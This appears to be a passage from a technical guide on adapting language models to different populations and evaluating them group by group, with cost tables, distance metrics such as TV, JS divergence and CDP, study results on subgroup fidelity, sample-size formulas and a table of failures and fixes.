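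All three approaches need a similar amount of computing for initial training. If one pass over one population's comparisons takes one unit of computing, ten separate models take ten units. Interpolation needs the same ten models, and a conditional model takes about ten units in a single run over all the data.

Training a separate model for every mixture of objectives that users might want is impractical. Ten objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 allow 92,378 different mixtures. Interpolation and conditioning can produce any of them without further training.

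Jang and colleagues trained on every combination of preferences, so they argue that the resources needed for conditional training grow exponentially with the number of preferences. That argument does not apply to ten populations with one objective each, which need only ten labels. A developer who also wants mixtures can sample them at random, as Xie and colleagues do.

The memory needed to serve several populations depends on whether each one gets a full copy of the model, an extra head, or an adapter. The 7-billion-parameter model in Shen and colleagues' test occupied 14.6 gigabytes, so ten full copies would need 146 gigabytes. Each extra head added about 1 gigabyte, so a model with ten heads would need about 24 gigabytes. The adapters in Xie and colleagues' three-objective test had 6.3 million parameters each, or about 13 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ten adapters of that size would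 add less than 1% to the memory needed for one model.

Combining reward models during generation is slower than using a single one. Xie and colleagues took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens with one shared reward model and 18.6 seconds with three separate ones. If each additional reward model adds the same amount of time, mixing ten would take about 53 seconds. A user who wants only one population's standard would need only that population's reward model.

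| | Ten separate models | Interpolation | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 3,000 to 100,000 | The same | The same, or fewer where populations share features |
| Initial training | 10 units | 10 units | About 10 units, in one run |
| Training for a new mixture | At least 1 unit | None | None, if training included mixtures |
| Adding an eleventh population | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 unit, or 11 to retrain on everything |
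| Memory | 146 GB as full copies, under 15 GB as adapters | The same for storage, plus up to 14.6 GB for each blend in use | About 14.6 GB |
| Who needs the comparisons | Each population's own trainer | Each population's own trainer | Usually whoever trains the shared model |
| What the system learns about a user | A population | A set of weights | A population, a set of weights or a value profile |

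Retraining a conditional model on every population's data protects what it learned from the existing populations, since training it only on the new population's data could damage that learning.

Separate training has a privacy advantage. Rame and colleagues point out that their method suits settings where data must stay private, because each participant can train its own model and share only the parameters. This reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it, since a trained model can still reveal something about its data. The risk is greatest for a small population, because a model trained on one community lead's ratings is largely a record of that person's judgments.

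All three approaches can reveal something sensitive about a user. Choosing the model for a religious minority or a disability community suggests that the user belongs to it. A value profile is more detailed, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed, revocable consent as a precondition for using one. They also warn that people are likely to find answers matched to their values more persuasive, so someone could use the same profile to manipulate them.

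Separate adapters on one shared model look like the best starting point for ten populations that each want their own answers. They use little memory, keep each population's data separate, and let the developer add or correct one population's adapter without retraining the others. Conditioning becomes more attractive when some populations have too few judgments to train an adapter well, because the model can then apply what it learns from the other populations to them.

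## Testing whether each population has been served

A developer who has trained ten adapters still needs to find out whether each population is better off than it would be with one shared model. An average over all users cannot answer this, so the developer needs a *disaggregated evaluation*, which measures results separately for each group:

1. **Name the population and the behaviour.** "The model gives the same range of answers as adults in Kenya" is a claim that someone can check. "The model respects African values" is not.
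2. **Collect new judgments from members.** As in the earlier tests of scorers, neither the people nor the prompts should appear in the training data.
3. **Compare the alternatives.** On the same prompts, members should also judge the pooled model and a version made for a different population. If they like that other version just as much, the adaptation may have improved the model in general without fitting them in particular.
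4. **Report every group.** Each result needs a number of raters and a margin of error, even for groups that did badly or were too small to settle anything.

Wu and Bodhwani add that developers should state how they obtained the model's answers. Sampled answers, first-token probabilities, and percentages the model generates when prompted for them are different measurements.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

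Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for testing Overton pluralism, which means covering the range of reasonable views. *Coverage* is the share of people's positions that the model includes, and *validity* is the share of the model's positions that people support. If members of a population support four positions and the model lists five, three of which match, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. A model could reach full coverage by listing every possible position, but its validity would fall.

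The same survey sorts papers by the form of pluralism they test and by the people whose judgments define success. Of 70 papers, 29 specified both clearly enough to include. Some fit more than one cell, which gives 38 entries:

| Form of pluralism | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

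Under its search rules, the survey found no paper that tested whether a model covers the views a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable. A developer who wants to present the family-first population's range of opinion fairly would therefore have to build that test, starting by asking members of that population which views they consider reasonable.

### A perfect total with both groups wrong

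Wu and Bodhwani give an example of how an overall average can mislead. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but the model chooses A with probability 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Overall, both the people and the model choose A half the time.

Total variation distance, the measure used earlier for a single pair, extends to any number of answers:

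TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

The overall distance is zero. For each group, it is ½ · (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. A model that ignored the groups and always split its answers evenly would be 0.3 away from each, half the adapted model's distance.

Averaging the groups' distances would reveal this reversal but can still hide a poor result for a small group. Suppose a model matches 95% of users perfectly and has a distance of 0.6 for the other 5%. The average distance is 0.03 if each user counts equally and 0.30 if each group does, so the 0.6 is visible only when each group's distance is reported separately.

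### Answers that the model never gives

A small distance within one group can also hide a serious omission. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70%, 20% and 10% of a subgroup choose three answers, and the model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the third answer, which one member in ten would choose.

A second model, added here for comparison, has the same distance but keeps all three answers:

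| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | TV distance | JS divergence | KL(people ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% | – | – | – |
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.057 | infinite |
| Second model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. With the base-2 logarithms used here, it ranges from 0 to 1. JS divergence separates the two models, but 0.057 still looks small on that scale. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found a similar problem in security surveys. Models looked close to human experts on a score based on JS divergence, but a chi-square score showed large mismatches for most of the models.

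Developers should therefore list the answers that a meaningful share of the group gives and check directly whether the model gives each one. If the model gave an answer 10% of the time, that answer would be missing from 29 independent samples only about 5% of the time. For an answer given 1% of the time, reaching the same 5% level takes about 300 samples.

### The steering test

Suppose 60% of the family-first population thinks the woman with the job offer should stay near her parents. The model recommends staying 50% of the time by default and 90% of the time when a prompt names the population. Naming the population moves the output in the right direction but overshoots, leaving it 30 points from the population's own judgment instead of 10.

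The steering test from Wu and Bodhwani measures this change against the group's judgments. If P_u is the distribution of group u's judgments and D is a distance such as TV, then

gain_u = D(default answers, P_u) − D(answers conditioned on u, P_u)

Here the gain is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so conditioning made the model less faithful to the group. A developer who measured only the change in output would see a 40-point shift and might report success. The gain should also hold when the group's description is reworded, and conditioning should leave unrelated abilities intact.

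Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, made this comparison for ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and sampled 500 answers per question from versions of Phi-3-mini, a small language model. Prompting the model to answer as a member of each group brought its answers closer to those of nine groups but further from those of liberals. Adapters trained on each group's Reddit posts brought its answers closer to those of all ten.

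Prompting produced less varied answers than the group's members gave, often just a single typical answer, while the adapters often produced more disagreement than the members showed.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers to different questions were related in the same way as people's. For each pair of questions, they measured how the average answers varied together across the ten groups, then correlated the model's pattern across all pairs with the human one. The correlation was 0.16 for prompting and 0.09 for the adapters. The same comparison between two random halves of the human respondents gave 0.999, so sampling noise cannot explain the model's low correlations. A model can therefore pass the steering test on individual questions and still combine opinions in ways the groups do not.

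### Questions on which the groups agree

A test should include questions that the human groups answer alike, because if the model's answers for those groups differ widely, the model has invented the difference. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) counts a case as a spurious split when the human groups differ by at most 10 percentage points and the model's simulated groups differ by at least 25.

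Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answered 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. In each sampled case, the models answered one question as a person with a real respondent's demographic profile. There were 993 cases for the General Social Survey and 1,458 for the World Values Survey. The human figures came from larger pools of 14,704 and 91,774 respondents, respectively.

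The models produced spurious splits in up to 41% of combinations of question and demographic category in the international data. They exaggerated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. In 50–72% of combinations, they also misidentified which group tended to answer highest on the scale.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a person's group explains the variation in answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

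Part of an exaggeration like this can come from asking a model for a single answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large one say yes. Group membership then explains 4% of the variation among people, but it explains 100% of the variation in the model's answers if the model always gives each group's most common answer. But Chen and colleagues also found the exaggeration when they asked the models for a percentage for each option, so the question format cannot account for all of it.

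### Flattening and caricature between countries

A model *flattens* countries when its answers for them are more alike than people's answers are, and *caricatures* them when its answers differ more. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure both with one ratio. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions, giving each country equal weight, and compute the JS divergence of each country from that average. The mean over countries and questions is the *cultural divergence* (CD). The score is

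CDP = CD of the model's answers / CD of people's answers

A score below 100% indicates flattening, and a score above 100% indicates caricature. The score is easy to misread because JS divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. Suppose people in two countries choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and the model gives 60% and 40%. The model keeps a third of the gap, but its CDP is only 10%. The square root of the score roughly estimates how much of the gap the model keeps.

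Chae and colleagues simulated 300 respondents per country with four open-weight models and three kinds of prompt. They used six countries for questions on values and three for a personality test. The last column applies the square-root approximation to their scores.

| Information in the prompt | CDP across eight tests | Approximate size of gaps, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
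| A short persona, expanded into a profile | 44–99% | 0.7 to 1.0 times |
| Detailed attributes drawn from a fixed list | 14–59% | 0.4 to 0.8 times |

The detailed prompts came closest by JS divergence to each country's answers in six of the eight tests, but they reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight. The researchers drew the attributes without regard to country, which may explain part of this reduction.

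CDP measures only how much groups differ, so a model that reversed two groups would still score 100%. Developers should therefore report CDP alongside each country's own distance.

### How well current models match subgroups

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, combine several of these checks. They compared eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with answers to four World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. Dividing respondents from five countries by survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status gave up to 687 groups. The framework has three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

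- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers for a group and the group's own.
- **Adaptability** compares the typical distance between two groups in the model's answers with the typical distance among people.
- **Structure** is the rank correlation between those two sets of distances, with negative values counted as zero. It is high when the pairs of groups that differ most among people also differ most in the model's answers.

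Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of obtaining answers, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. A baseline that ignores demographics and gives every group the survey's average answers had an accuracy between 0.85 and 0.92, and did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations.

The structure score should allow for noise, because dividing respondents so finely leaves sampling error in each group's answers, which lowers the score that even a perfect model could reach. Splitting the human data in half, as Williams and colleagues did, would show by how much.

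Among the models without extra fine-tuning, 43 of 52 combinations had smaller differences between groups than people did, and nine had larger ones. Chen and colleagues, however, mostly found exaggerated differences. The two studies used different questions, prompts and measures, and Chae and colleagues showed that changing the prompt alone can reverse the result. On the same questions about values, Gemma-3-4B scored 289% with one prompt and 16% with another. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model generally shrinks or exaggerates group differences, and has to test the deployed version with its actual prompts.

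Fine-tuning on a country's survey answers did not reliably help. When da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned models on Mexican data, the models' average answers for Mexico moved 0.038 closer to the survey's, but a combined score for groups within Mexico fell by 0.010.

Predicting individuals' answers is even harder. On the US questions in Chen and colleagues, the best model chose the person's actual answer 58.9% of the time. A lookup table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics did equally well, and a simple regression reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the models scored between 17% and 28%, compared with about 39% for the lookup table.

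*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader benchmark, tested 45 models on 20 datasets with more than 13,000 combinations of question and group. A score of 100 means a perfect match to the group's answers, and 0 means the model did no better than giving every answer equal probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Models had the most trouble with groups defined by religion or ideology. The researchers left out groups that combine several traits because too few people had answered in each. These are 2025 models, but the newer results above show the same difficulty with subgroups.

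*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar drop in a simulator trained on a small pilot survey. The simulator's agreement with people was 0.85 overall and 0.40 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The conservative subsample was small, so the paper treats the difference as suggestive.

All of these studies test whether a model can predict answers to fixed questions. They don't show whether members of a group would accept its advice or pictures. Testing that requires ratings of the outputs themselves. For images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) provides such ratings from several demographic groups, with comments explaining them. Black raters, for example, agreed more closely with policy-based assessments of bias. An image test also has to distinguish the people shown in an image from the people judging it.

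### What automated judges and simulated raters can establish

An automated judge can check which values an answer expresses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite validation studies in which a language model labelled the values expressed in a text and agreed with the human consensus more often than individual annotators agreed with one another. These results support using such a judge to check whether an answer expresses respect for tradition, but they do not show that people who care about tradition would like the answer.

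Simulated raters are meant to supply that second kind of judgment, but the subgroup results give little reason to trust them with it. They are better at matching overall distributions. When Chen and colleagues asked models for percentages, the models' JS divergence from the US population was only 0.011 to 0.023. Simulated raters can therefore help with trial runs, such as finding confusing questions before people answer them. But if a simulated rater shares a stereotype with the model under test, it may give a high score to a caricature.

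Developers can use human ratings to measure and correct an automated judge's error for each group. Suppose the judge approves 70% of 2,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge alone approves 16% and the group's members alone approve 4%. The judge's approval rate is therefore 12 points too high, and the corrected rate is 58%.

The standard error of the corrected figure is 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 human ratings alone, so the judge adds very little information. If the judge and the human raters disagreed about only 5% of answers, in the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.9 points. An automated judge saves human effort only when it agrees closely with the group being studied, and a correction measured on one group may be wrong for another.

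### How many ratings a test needs

Suppose p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that two groups find acceptable. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent ratings needed from each group is about

n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Testing many groups raises the requirement. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone outside it and applies a Bonferroni correction. The table shows how a correction for ten comparisons affects the numbers when the two sides are equally large:

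| Approval rates | Ratings per group, one comparison | Ratings per group, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 150 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 | 600 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,370 | 2,330 |

These figures are correct only if every rating is independent, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If each person rates m answers, and any two of their ratings have a correlation of ρ, the number of ratings needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9. Detecting the 10-point gap in a single comparison then takes about 1,020 ratings from each group, or 51 people per group.

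In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulated comparisons of two models. On a dataset of toxic comments, a difference in accuracy reached significance with 500 ratings when they ignored who had rated which comments, but took 2,500 when they kept each rater's batch of comments together.

Researchers disagree about how to spend a fixed number of ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more items once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many items twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results. The choice depends on what the developer wants to claim about a group. The developer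 should cover many prompts to estimate how often the group finds the model's answers acceptable, but needs many members to answer the same question to compare the model with the group's spread of opinion on it.

Results for small groups will often be uncertain. If 14 of 20 members approve of the model's answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Sampling error also pushes distances above zero, so a small group can look badly served by chance alone. For a group that is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a perfect model would show an average distance of 0.09 with 20 respondents and 0.02 with 500.

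Statistical models that share information between groups can help when a group has few observations. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for some groups with fewer than 25 observations. Like the partial pooling described earlier, this sharing can hide a real gap, so each group's own result should appear beside the model's estimate.

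Failing to find a gap between populations does not show that there is none. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's account of testing its own medical-approval software, sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points in advance. If a comparison had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, the company calls the result inconclusive. A developer of a generative model can apply the same rule when comparing how well the model serves each population.

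### Failures and what to change

| Failure | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reversed | The total matches, but each group's distance is large | Check the group labels and which adapter each group receives, then retest |
| Minority answer missing | The distance is small, but an answer that members give never appears | Add that answer to the training comparisons, and strengthen the KL penalty |
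| Steering overshoots | The output moves toward the group's view, but the steering gain is negative | Replace the group label with members' actual judgments, or strengthen the KL penalty |
| Invented differences | The model's answers diverge on questions where the groups agree | Include those questions in training, and share more of the model between the groups |
| Flattening | CDP is well below 100%, or every group gets nearly the average answers | Collect more judgments on questions that divide the groups, and give distinctive groups their own adapters |
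| Caricature | CDP is well above 100% | Remove bare country or identity labels from prompts, and train on full answer distributions |
| Differences between the wrong groups | Adaptability is near 1, but structure is near 0 | Check the human data for noise, then train on each group's own judgments |
| Improvement not specific to the group | Members like another group's version just as much | Use one shared model for both groups |
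| Judge and members disagree | The automated score rises, but members' ratings do not | Measure the judge's error for that group, and rely on human ratings until it is small |
| Too few ratings | The margin of error includes both no gap and an unacceptable one | Report the result as inconclusive, and recruit more members |
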